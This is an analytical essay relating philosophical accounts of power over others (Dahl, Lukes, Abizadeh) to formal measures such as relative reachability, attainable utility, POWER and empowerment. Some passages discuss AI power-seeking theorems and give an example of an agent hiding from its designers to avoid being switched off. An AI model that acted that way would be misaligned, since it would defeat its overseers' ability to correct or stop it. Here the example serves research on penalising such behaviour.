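# Extending option-based definitions of power to power over other agents

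## Power to bring about outcomes and power over other agents

Writers on politics and society use "power" in two senses, which philosophers call *power to* and *power over*. *Power to* is an ability to bring things about, such as the ability to open a door or build a house. *Power over* is a relation between agents, such as the power an employer has over an employee or a judge has over a defendant.

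Computer scientists have since given the first sense a mathematical form. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They compute it by averaging how well an agent could do across many possible goals, and call the result POWER. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is based on how far an agent's actions determine what it later senses. Both measures are option-based because they start from the states an agent can reach or the value it could attain.

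These measures are defined for a single agent acting on an environment. When the environment contains other agents, the definitions leave open whether the ability to achieve many goals includes control over what those agents choose. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Part of the difficulty predates the mathematics, since philosophers disagree about how power to bring about outcomes is related to power over other agents.

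### Is power over a kind of power to?

Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both "power to" and "power over" in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. In 1640, he had written that power is only the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Peter Morriss uses the first sense, defining power as the capacity to effect outcomes. Robert Dahl uses the second in *The Concept of Power* (1957), where A's power over B depends on how far A can get B to act differently from how B otherwise would. Theorists in the first group often say that "power over" is a kind of "power to", and those in the second often answer that the social aspects of "power to" are reducible to "power over".

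Steven Lukes, in *Power* (2005), argues for the species view, on which power over is a sub-species of power to. He begins with John Locke's definition of power as being able to make or receive a change, and adds the ability to resist one. Power in this sense is a capacity, which its holder may never use. Applied to people, it has two variants, power to and power over. In 1974, Lukes had objected to defining power as power to because he thought this hides the conflict in which some people exercise power over others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts.

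One argument for the species view is that B's doing x is an outcome like any other, so if A can make B do x, A has the power to bring that outcome about. The argument looks sound, but it works only if the list of outcomes includes what B does. If the world is described only by whether a certain door is open, A's ability to make a guard open it counts exactly as much as A's ability to open it by hand, because the description leaves out what the guard does.

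Some writers reject the reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that "power to" and "power over" express fundamentally different concepts, which no single account should try to integrate. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues instead that they are two aspects of one concept. Writers usually distinguish them by saying that power over is relational and power to is a disposition of one person, but she argues that power to refers to social relations as well. In a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, she says that both consist in changing someone else's incentives and in obtaining a particular outcome.

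There is some truth in this. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out that in a society, even the power to lift boulders depends on other people not being disposed to stop the lifter, for instance because of who owns the boulders. But the claim about incentives seems too strong. Someone who lifts a boulder that nobody minds him lifting has changed nobody's incentives. Although people depend on one another for their abilities, lifting a boulder can still be different from getting someone else to lift it. Morriss replied to Pansardi in defence of the distinction, and *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges their exchange inconclusive.

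Accounts of power also disagree about resistance. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. Abizadeh thinks people are drawn to reduce all social power to power over others because they confuse power over others with power despite resistance. He defines power as an agent's capacity, within a given social structure, to effect some outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition makes all agential power social. He replaces resistance with the people the agent affects in producing the outcome, whom he calls "patients". A patient need not have resisted, or done anything at all.

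Even someone who accepts the species view has reason to measure power to and power over separately. Lukes takes from Morriss the point that a society can fail its members in two ways: they may lack the power to meet their own needs, or they may be subject to the power of others. Either can occur without the other. Lukes agrees that it is a "paranoid" fallacy to assume that anyone who lacks power must be subject to someone else's, though he insists that discriminating landlords and corrupt officials do often keep people powerless. If a measure gave each person a single number for how much they can achieve, that number would fall in both situations, and we could not tell from it alone whether someone else had reduced it.

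Wide definitions are better than narrow ones for comparing measures. *Power to* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whoever or whatever else is involved. *Power over* is an agent's ability to affect what another agent chooses or what happens to that agent. The second definition includes both abilities because an agent can have one without the other.

### The vocabulary of decisions and games

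Option-based measures use terms from Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of one agent acting step by step. Suppose an agent A stands before a door. A *state* is a description of how things are at one moment, such as the door being shut. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as pushing the door. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each next state, so a push might open the door nine times in ten. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as pushing when the door is shut and waiting when it is open.

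Goals enter through the *reward*, a number attached to each state: 1 for every step at which the door is open, 0 for every step at which it is shut. The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: with γ = 0.9, an open door one step from now is worth 0.9 today. *Value* is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards when the agent starts in a given state and follows a given policy:

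$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a door that is open now and stays open forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *attainable value* for a goal is the highest value that any policy can secure for it. Someone who wanted the door shut would have a different reward and, in general, a different attainable value in the same environment.

In ordinary usage, we judge an agent's power even by goals it does not have, though this may seem odd. In his 2025 paper, Abizadeh tests any supposed power by asking whether the outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. He applies this test to John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill still had that power, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

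When another agent has goals of its own, the problem becomes a *game*, where each agent's result also depends on what the others do. For example, A decides whether to threaten a guard, and the guard decides whether to open the door. A *strategy* is an agent's complete plan for a game, as a policy is for a decision process. The guard's strategy might be to open the door if A threatens and otherwise keep it shut. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against what the others are doing. If the guard will lose 2 by opening the door and 10 by refusing, opening it is the best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, each a best response to the others. Two drivers who both keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching sides alone.

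Real agents do not always play best responses. A less restrictive description of the other agent is its *response rule*, the probability that it takes each action given what the first agent does. A response rule describes an agent's behaviour, not the reasons for it, so it can also describe something that does not act for reasons.

### Four cases

Four small cases, each with an agent A and a door, are enough to distinguish the measures. The numbers for the guard are losses in arbitrary units.

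| Case | What A can do | Chance that the door opens | What the guard can lose | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threaten the guard with dismissal, at no cost to A | 0.99 if A threatens, 0.01 if not | 2 by opening, 10 by dismissal | A has power over the guard's choice |
| Machine | Operate a lock that stands in the guard's place | 0.99 if A operates it, 0.01 if not | There is no guard | A has power over no person |
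| Second route | Threaten the guard, or open the door or hold it shut himself | As in the threat case through the guard; as A pleases by his own hand | As in the threat case | A's power over the guard is real but superfluous |
| Seizure | Take the guard's savings | 0.5 whatever A does | 10, the savings | A has power over the guard's welfare and none over his choice |

The probabilities in the *threat case* come from an example by Dahl. A student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request doesn't change this. When the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to about ninety-nine in a hundred, and Dahl concludes that the teacher has some power over what Jones reads. The threat works on the guard because it makes refusing worse than opening the door. Without the threat, he loses 2 by opening and nothing by keeping the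 door shut. Under threat, he still loses 2 by opening but loses 10 by refusing. A guard who never erred would always open the door when A threatened him and never otherwise. The probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 mean that the guard errs one time in a hundred, with or without a threat.

If A wants the door open and the guard makes no errors, it is a Nash equilibrium for A to threaten and for the guard to plan to open the door only under threat. In a second equilibrium, the guard plans to refuse no matter what, and A never threatens. A gains nothing by threatening a guard who will refuse, and the guard loses nothing by having a plan he never has to carry out. This equilibrium is fragile, because if A did threaten, the guard would do better to give way. But its existence means that the payoffs alone do not determine what A can achieve. That also depends on which plan the guard follows, which the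 response rule specifies in the threat case.

In the *machine case*, a lock replaces the guard and the probabilities stay the same. A can do as much to the door by operating the lock as he could by threatening the guard, so his power to get the door open is the same, but few people would say that he has power over anyone. Dahl grants that common speech applies the word "power" to inanimate objects, but he confines his own definition to relations among people, partly to keep the task manageable. A better reason comes from a distinction that Lukes takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, between natural powers, such as the power of fire to burn wood, and "two-way" powers, which their holder can exercise or withhold at will. The guard's ability to open the door is two-way. He could refuse and accept dismissal, and A's power over him consists in making that option unattractive. The lock has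 no two-way ability for A to influence.

In the *second-route case*, A faces the same guard with the same response rule, but A can also open or shut the door himself. His power over the guard therefore adds nothing to what he can do about the door. Yet it would be strange to infer that he has no power over the guard, who is just as frightened of dismissal as before. This judgement fits the principle, defended in Abizadeh's 2025 paper, that an agent can exercise power effectively by an intentional action even when the outcome would have come about without that action. Whether the threat is superfluous also depends on how the outcome is described. If A wants the guard to be the one who opens the door, perhaps to humiliate him, A needs the threat because he cannot achieve that outcome by opening the door himself.

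The *seizure case* reverses the threat case. A can harm the guard as much as dismissal would, but the guard opens the door half the time whatever A does. A therefore has no power, by Dahl's definition, over whether the guard opens the door. But A clearly has power by the definition Lukes came to prefer, which includes the ability to affect other people's interests for better or worse. The guard is also a patient in Kolodny's sense.

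*Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control* (Callahan, 1973), a master's thesis, takes its terms for this contrast from the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley. *Fate control* is the ability to affect another's outcomes regardless of what the other does, as parents can with a small infant. *Behaviour control* is the ability to make it worthwhile for the other to change his behaviour by changing one's own. An agent can turn the first into the second by making the outcome depend on what the other does. If A told the guard that he would take the savings only if the door stayed shut, the guard would lose 10 by refusing to open it. If the guard still lost 2 by opening it, he would face the same choice as in the threat case. The seizure case rules this out by fixing the guard's response rule at one half.

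The ability to harm someone and the ability to steer him are separable in practice as well as by definition, because people with fate control do not always convert it into control over behavior. Callahan had 40 men and 40 women supervise and pay a confederate who posed as a worker addressing envelopes. The men used pay to press for better work when they had wide discretion over it and their own earnings depended on the worker's output, but the differences were not large. An earlier experiment by Wyer and Polen had found no significant effect of either condition.

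## How single-agent measures count options

The machine case has only one agent, so single-agent measures apply to it directly. Reachability, attainable value and empowerment all measure options, but they define and weight options differently.

### Reachability

The simplest way to measure someone's options is to list the states he can reach. When outcomes depend on chance, the list could include every state that some policy reaches with a probability above zero, or only the states the agent can reach for certain. Turner and colleagues use the first, more permissive rule when they define which states are reachable after an action, so anyone with a lottery ticket can reach great wealth. Under the strict rule, A cannot open the door in one try, because the lock fails one time in a hundred. Neither rule measures how much operating the lock raises the chance that the door opens, because the door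 might open whether or not A operates the lock, but isn't certain to open in either case.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a graded definition. They treat the reachability of a state y from a state x as the attainable value for a goal that rewards only arrival at y:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

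Here N is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from x to y, and a run that never arrives contributes nothing. Without discounting (γ = 1), R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. In that case, y is possibly reachable from x if R is above 0 and certainly reachable if R is 1.

Suppose A can try the lock at every step until the door opens. Without discounting, the open door has a reachability of 1. It would also have a reachability of 1 if A could only wait and the door had a one-in-a-hundred chance of opening at each step, because it would eventually open. Only discounting distinguishes having a good lock from having a lot of time. With γ = 0.9, the reachability is 0.90 if A can try the lock and 0.08 if A can only wait.

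Krakovna and colleagues wanted a way to penalise side effects, such as a robot's breaking a vase that its designers forgot to mention. One simple penalty depends on whether the robot can still get back to some baseline state, such as the one it started in. The trouble is that this penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, since either makes return impossible. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

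$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

In this formula, s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline and |𝒮| is the number of states. For example, three vases that the robot can break but not mend can be whole or broken in eight combinations, and the robot can reach all eight while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase rules out the four combinations in which it is whole, so the penalty is 4/8. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 6/8, and breaking the third raises it to 7/8. The penalty grows with each broken vase, but the second adds only half as much as the first because the measure counts combinations rather than individual vases.

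The choice of baseline matters when things other than the agent also change the environment. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it if it arrives. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must keep its starting state reachable has a reason to take the dish off the belt. It has no such reason if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted. But with that baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt will then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and trace the delayed effects of both. In their tests, relative reachability with this baseline avoided both problems and distinguished large damage from small.

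### Attainable value and POWER

Reachability covers only goals of one kind, which consist in getting to a particular state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the penalty to arbitrary goals. They gave an agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalised each action by how much it changed the agent's prospects for each of them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

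Q_i(s, a) is the attainable value for goal i after the agent takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The paper uses the term *attainable utility* for what this report calls attainable value. If there is one goal per state, each rewarding only that state, the penalty is close to relative reachability, except that it counts gains as well as losses. It counts gains because an agent that hides from its designers to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

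The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what the designers wanted. In small gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated reward functions could be enough to prevent side effects. The paper infers from this that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, it makes sense to call some states powerful without specifying a goal. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the penalty and POWER as parts of one inquiry into how pursuing one goal affects the ability to pursue others.

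POWER starts from *average optimal value*, the attainable value of a state averaged over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

Turner and colleagues, who wanted to prove theorems about when optimal policies tend to seek power, found two faults in this average. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because an agent that hardly discounts adds up rewards almost forever. They correct both:

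$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into a weighted average reward per step. POWER therefore lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

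Their main example draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In a dead end, a state the agent can never leave, the average reward is 1/2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is therefore 1/2 × 10 = 5. Subtracting the first reward leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 1/2.

If the agent can instead either stay in its current state for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there for good, it will choose whichever state has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, because two random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into three parts of equal average length. The average optimal value is therefore 1/2 for the first step plus 9 × 2/3 for the rest, or 6.5. Subtracting 1/2 leaves 6, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 2/3. Any other discount rate between 0 and 1 would give the same two results.

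By the same reasoning, three lasting options give 3/4 and ten give 10/11, so each new option adds less than the one before. A temporary option also adds less than a lasting one. If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but must come straight back, POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

The dead end has a POWER of 1/2, even though the agent has no choices there, because an agent gets 1/2 on average from a state it did not choose. Only the excess over 1/2 reflects any ability to choose, so a POWER of 2/3 does not mean "a third more power" than 1/2.

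#### Which goals, and which states?

These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. Suppose the only goal in the distribution assigns a reward of 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else. Then the dead end has a POWER of 1, and the state with two options has a POWER of 0 if the agent can't get from there to the dead end. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states over all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. If state A's options include a relabelled copy of state B's, then A has more POWER than B in at least as many shuffles as B has more than A.

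Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this tells us little about what a particular agent will do, since an agent pursues its own goals rather than shuffled versions of them. That is a fair objection to a prediction about behaviour, but it matters less for a measure of power, because an agent can have a power it will never want to use, as Mill did.

Another of Thorstad's arguments does raise a problem for the measure. He imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, and the agent can move freely between them or stay in any of them, the agent's POWER there is 9/10, compared with 2/3 for two real options.

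One could reply that hardly anyone would care which of the nine states the agent was in. If we give all nine the same reward, POWER drops back to 1/2. This shows that drawing rewards independently was not a neutral starting point, because it treats any two states as equally likely to differ in value, however similar they are. Dividing one state into several can therefore raise POWER even when the agent has gained nothing that matters.

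In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to rank situations by how much power they give an agent, without choosing a particular distribution of goals. He represents an agent's options as the lotteries it can bring about, where a *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. An agent with more power in this sense can do at least as well for every goal. However, this definition often can't rank two situations, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries includes the other.

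If we allow relabelling here as well, an extra option may not make a situation any more attractive. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. One situation offers a single lottery, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second situation offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second situation contains a relabelled copy of the first situation's lottery, plus another lottery. Yet an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either situation, because its preference depends only on whether it values the first outcome above the second. The additional lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen the second situation without it.

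Average attainable value does increase with the additional lottery, from about 0.50 in the first situation to 0.53 in the second when rewards are independent and uniform. The agents who benefit do better, though there are no more of them. Tarsney proves that no ranking that agents with random goals tend to follow can compare every pair of situations. POWER can be used to compare any two states, but only because someone has first decided which goals to average over.

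#### Options the agent cannot find

Attainable value assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can exaggerate its power. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. There is a policy under which you pick the winning ticket, but it would be wrong to say that you have the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about.

They illustrate the difference with an environment that has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Once it learns how to reach the three easy states, its POWER is 3/4, and if it could find all five, it would be 5/6. The environment doesn't change, so this version of POWER depends on what the agent knows as well as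 what the environment allows.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it later senses, without requiring a distribution of goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. The measure is meant to capture this kind of preparedness.

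It comes from information theory, where the *entropy* of a variable is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the agent's action and S is what it senses afterwards, then

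$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S\mid A)$$

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know A. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any choice of these frequencies can produce, and empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1};A_t)$$

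A lever opens a door whenever the agent pulls it and shuts the door whenever the agent leaves it alone. If the agent always pulls the lever, the door is always open, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and mutual information is 0. If the agent pulls it half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the door. Knowing what the agent did removes all of it, so mutual information is 1 bit. No other frequency gives a higher value, so empowerment is also 1 bit. An agent that always pulls the lever still has an empowerment of 1 bit, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

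When outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Two possible readings give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. We can also calculate empowerment for sequences of actions. For an agent moving through a ten-by-ten maze, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits over five steps. These correspond to about 11 reachable squares from the most confined position and about 46 from the most open.

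The number of steps has to be chosen with care. In a hundred steps, the agent could reach every square from every other, so every square, whether a corner or a crossroads, would have the same empowerment. *Conservative Agency* also criticizes empowerment as too sensitive to how actions are encoded, but it is sensitive only to some changes in encoding. Redefining one long stride as two short ones changes what the agent can reach in five steps, while adding a second lever that does exactly what the first does leaves channel capacity unchanged.

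Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another gridworld, an agent can push a box. If it can see the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, where it can bring about more distinguishable results. If it can't see the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can still push the box. This makes sense for a measure meant to guide an agent's own behaviour, but it seems wrong for a measure of power, because a man who pulls a lever in the dark still opens the door. The usual remedy is to calculate empowerment from the agent's actions to the full state of the environment.

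Unreliable control also affects empowerment and POWER differently. Suppose the lever has the intended effect only three times in four, and the door then stays as it is forever. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of its value under full control. POWER, with independent uniform rewards for the open and shut door, falls from 2/3 to 7/12. With no control it would be 1/2, so the agent keeps half of the benefit of control.

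#### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case. In the first, it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, a person starting in a hall might be able to enter either of two rooms but have to return to the hall after each visit. His empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because he could end up in either room, and 0 bits over an even number, because he can only end up in the hall. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

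The other case compares two environments in which an agent has two options for lunch and two for supper. In one environment it can choose the meals separately, but in the other its lunch determines its supper. Empowerment is 1 bit at lunch and 1 bit at supper in both environments, because it depends only on which states are reachable at a given time. But an agent that wants the first lunch and the second supper can have both if it chooses separately, and only one of them if lunch determines supper. POWER is higher when the choices are separate, because it depends on the whole sequence of states.

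Turner concludes in his dissertation that POWER seems better than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. These examples only partly support that conclusion. The original paper acknowledges that one could fix empowerment by measuring the channel from the agent's actions to whole sequences of states. The problem therefore comes from measuring at a single moment, not from using information theory. POWER also has the problem of choosing goals, which empowerment avoids, and the examples don't help with it.

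### One chooser

Reachability, POWER and empowerment are all calculated from the probability of each outcome given what the agent does. Reachability uses the best policy for getting to each state, POWER uses the best policy for each goal, and empowerment uses the most informative mixture of the agent's actions. Only the agent's choices vary in these formulas. If other people are present, their behaviour is already part of the probabilities. For example, the hungry human in the sushi restaurant eats any dish that reaches him, so in the model he is part of the environment, like the conveyor belt.

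## Dahl's measure of social power and its relation to attainable value

Dahl's measure involves two people from the start. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do so, but they would have done so anyway, and most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have power over them. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn where most would otherwise go straight ahead.

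### Base, means, scope and amount

Dahl considers it true but not very useful to say that the President has some power over Congress. A fuller statement of A's power over B has four parts. The *base* is everything A could draw on to affect B's behaviour, such as the President's patronage, veto and charm. The base has no effect until A uses it, and the *means* are the ways A does so, such as promising someone a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of responses that A can affect, such as passing a bill or killing it. The *amount* is how much A's action changes the probability of a response. In the threat case, the base is A's authority to dismiss the guard, the means is the threat, and the scope is whether the guard opens the door.

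If w is A's action and x is B's response, the amount of power is

$$M = p_1 - p_2 = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does } w) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not do } w)$$

In the threat case, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, the same as for the teacher and the student. In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on national television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. M is 0 when A's action makes no difference, and 1 when it always gets B to do something B would never do otherwise.

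M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday morning but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Here p₁ is 0, p₂ is 1 and M is −1. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily call this power, though he mentions that Stalin was often said to have such an effect on Congress when it voted on foreign aid.

Because M measures a change in probability, it can be large when A fails and small when A succeeds. In *Inter-nation influence revisited*, Baldwin compares two nations that each try to get another country to comply. One raises the probability of compliance from 0.1 to 0.9 but fails, and the other raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 and succeeds. M is 0.8 for the first nation and 0.1 for the second. Baldwin thinks that students of international politics mistakenly treat success as a measure of power when they contrast the success of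 nuclear deterrence with the failure of economic sanctions. Deterrence usually aims to stop a country from doing something it was unlikely to do anyway, while sanctions usually aim at something improbable.

Dahl adds two conditions. First, A's action must come before B's response. If a company's head of sales proposes every policy to the president before he announces it, the president may only seem to run the company, even though the top officials comply with each announcement. Second, there must be some connection between A and B, although Dahl leaves "connection" undefined. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, illustrates why correlation is not enough with the premiers of Hungary and Romania, who might behave alike without either influencing the other.

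These conditions are hard to check in practice. Dahl, March and Nasatir ranked 34 United States Senators by their influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954. They had no record of what each Senator did before a vote, so they used his own vote as evidence of which side he had worked for. Dahl points out that a "chameleon", who took no position beforehand and then voted with the side he expected to win, would get the highest rank if he always guessed correctly, even though he would have no influence on the Senate. For M to measure power, p₁ and p₂ must be the probabilities of what B would do if A acted and if A did not, with everything else the same. The probabilities in a Markov decision process also have this meaning, so we can calculate POWER from them.

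### From M to POWER

The following calculation applies POWER to Dahl's case of one action and one response. Neither Dahl nor Turner and colleagues make it. A chooses whether to act, B responds with x or not-x, and the result lasts. A's reward doesn't depend on the action itself. It is u at every later step if B does x and v if B does not, and we draw u and v independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

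If A acts, his expected reward per step is p₁u + (1 − p₁)v. If he does not, it is p₂u + (1 − p₂)v. The difference between them is M(u − v). An optimal A picks whichever is larger, and the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\text{best expected reward} = \text{average of the two} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|M|\,|u - v|$$

Over all goals, the first term averages 1/2, because u and v both do. Two uniform draws are 1/3 apart on average, so the second term averages |M|/6. Therefore

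$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|M|}{6}$$

The discount rate doesn't affect POWER here because the result lasts. POWER is 0.663 in the threat case and 0.55 for the President and the Senate. With complete control (|M| = 1), POWER is 2/3, the same as for an agent acting alone with two lasting options.

As in a dead end, A gets the 1/2 without any control, and gains the |M|/6 by being able to affect B's response. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly distinguished *luck*, a person's chance of getting what he wants without trying, from *decisiveness*, the amount by which trying raises that chance. For example, a country that wants peace with a peaceful neighbour would get it mostly through luck.

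If A has more than two actions, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of x replaces |M|. Dahl's Senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Dahl adds the effect of working for the bill to the effect of working against it, which cancels out the probability of x if the Senator does nothing. If that probability lies between the other two, the sum is the gap that determines POWER.

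| Case | p₁ | p₂ | M | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request to the student | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| President and Senate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Threat case | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.663 | 0.92 |
| Son who does the opposite | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.667 | 1 |

Empowerment, measured from A's action to B's response, ranks the four cases in the same order, but it depends on the two probabilities themselves as well as their difference. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.18 bits, while raising it from 0.35 to 0.65 gives only 0.07, although M is 0.3 both times. A change of a given size gives more empowerment near 0 or 1 because it leaves less uncertainty about B's response.

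Baldwin describes a related disagreement with the political scientist Karl Deutsch. Deutsch noticed that a little power seems to achieve spectacular results when it makes an improbable outcome highly improbable, and he wanted to revise the concept of amount of power to allow for this. Baldwin would keep the concept and change how we judge success. POWER fits Baldwin's view because it counts equal changes in probability equally, while empowerment is closer to Deutsch's.

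Simple reachability does worse than either. If we count every response that has some chance of occurring, A can reach two responses in each of the threat case, the Senate case, and the case where the teacher merely makes a polite request. If we count only the responses that A can bring about for certain, A can reach none in any of the three. Under that rule, A can reach both responses only when |M| is 1.

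Graded reachability avoids the problem. With one try and no discounting, A's best chance of getting x is the larger of p₁ and p₂, and his best chance of getting not-x is 1 minus the smaller of the two. These two chances add up to 1 + |M|, which is 1.98 in the threat case and 1.3 for the Senate.

None of these calculations requires B to be a person, so a lock with the guard's probabilities would give the same results. But the states must record B's response and leave out A's own action. Suppose the states in the street-corner example also record whether the man has given his command. He can then choose between two lasting states by speaking or staying silent, so his POWER is 2/3, even though M is still 0 and he has no power over the drivers.

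### The sign of M

POWER is the same over a son who always obeys as over one who always does the opposite. This is reasonable in one way. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, argues that negative power is still a positive ability to influence, because someone who has it can order the opposite of what he wants. *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976) makes the same point about voting, where someone who wanted a bill to pass, but whose support made that less likely, would pretend to oppose it.

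But this works only if A knows how B will react. Suppose A acts whenever he prefers x and does nothing whenever he prefers not-x, as someone who expected obedience would. His average reward is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{M}{6}$$

with the sign of M restored. The father who always asks for what he wants gets 1/3 on average, which is less than the 1/2 he would get if his son ignored him. As in Turner and colleagues' lottery example, attainable value credits an agent with a policy that it may not know to be the right one.

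The sign of M also depends on which response we call x. Dahl notes that a researcher could let x stand for Congress *defeating* a bill. M would then be positive if bills failed more often when the President put them in his programme, though we would ordinarily call that negative influence. So the sign is informative only if we know what A was trying to achieve.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's penalty for side effects discards the sign at a different stage. If the only goal is that B do x, and we ignore discounting, M equals the difference in attainable value between A acting and A doing nothing. Their penalty takes the absolute value of that difference, so we cannot tell from it whether A made x more or less likely.

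### Comparing power over different things

Dahl's measure M can compare two people's power only if the responses, and the people who make them, are comparable. For example, Dahl can get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks we can't say who has more power unless we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. He finds no valid way to combine the scope, the number of people who respond and the change in probability into a single scale.

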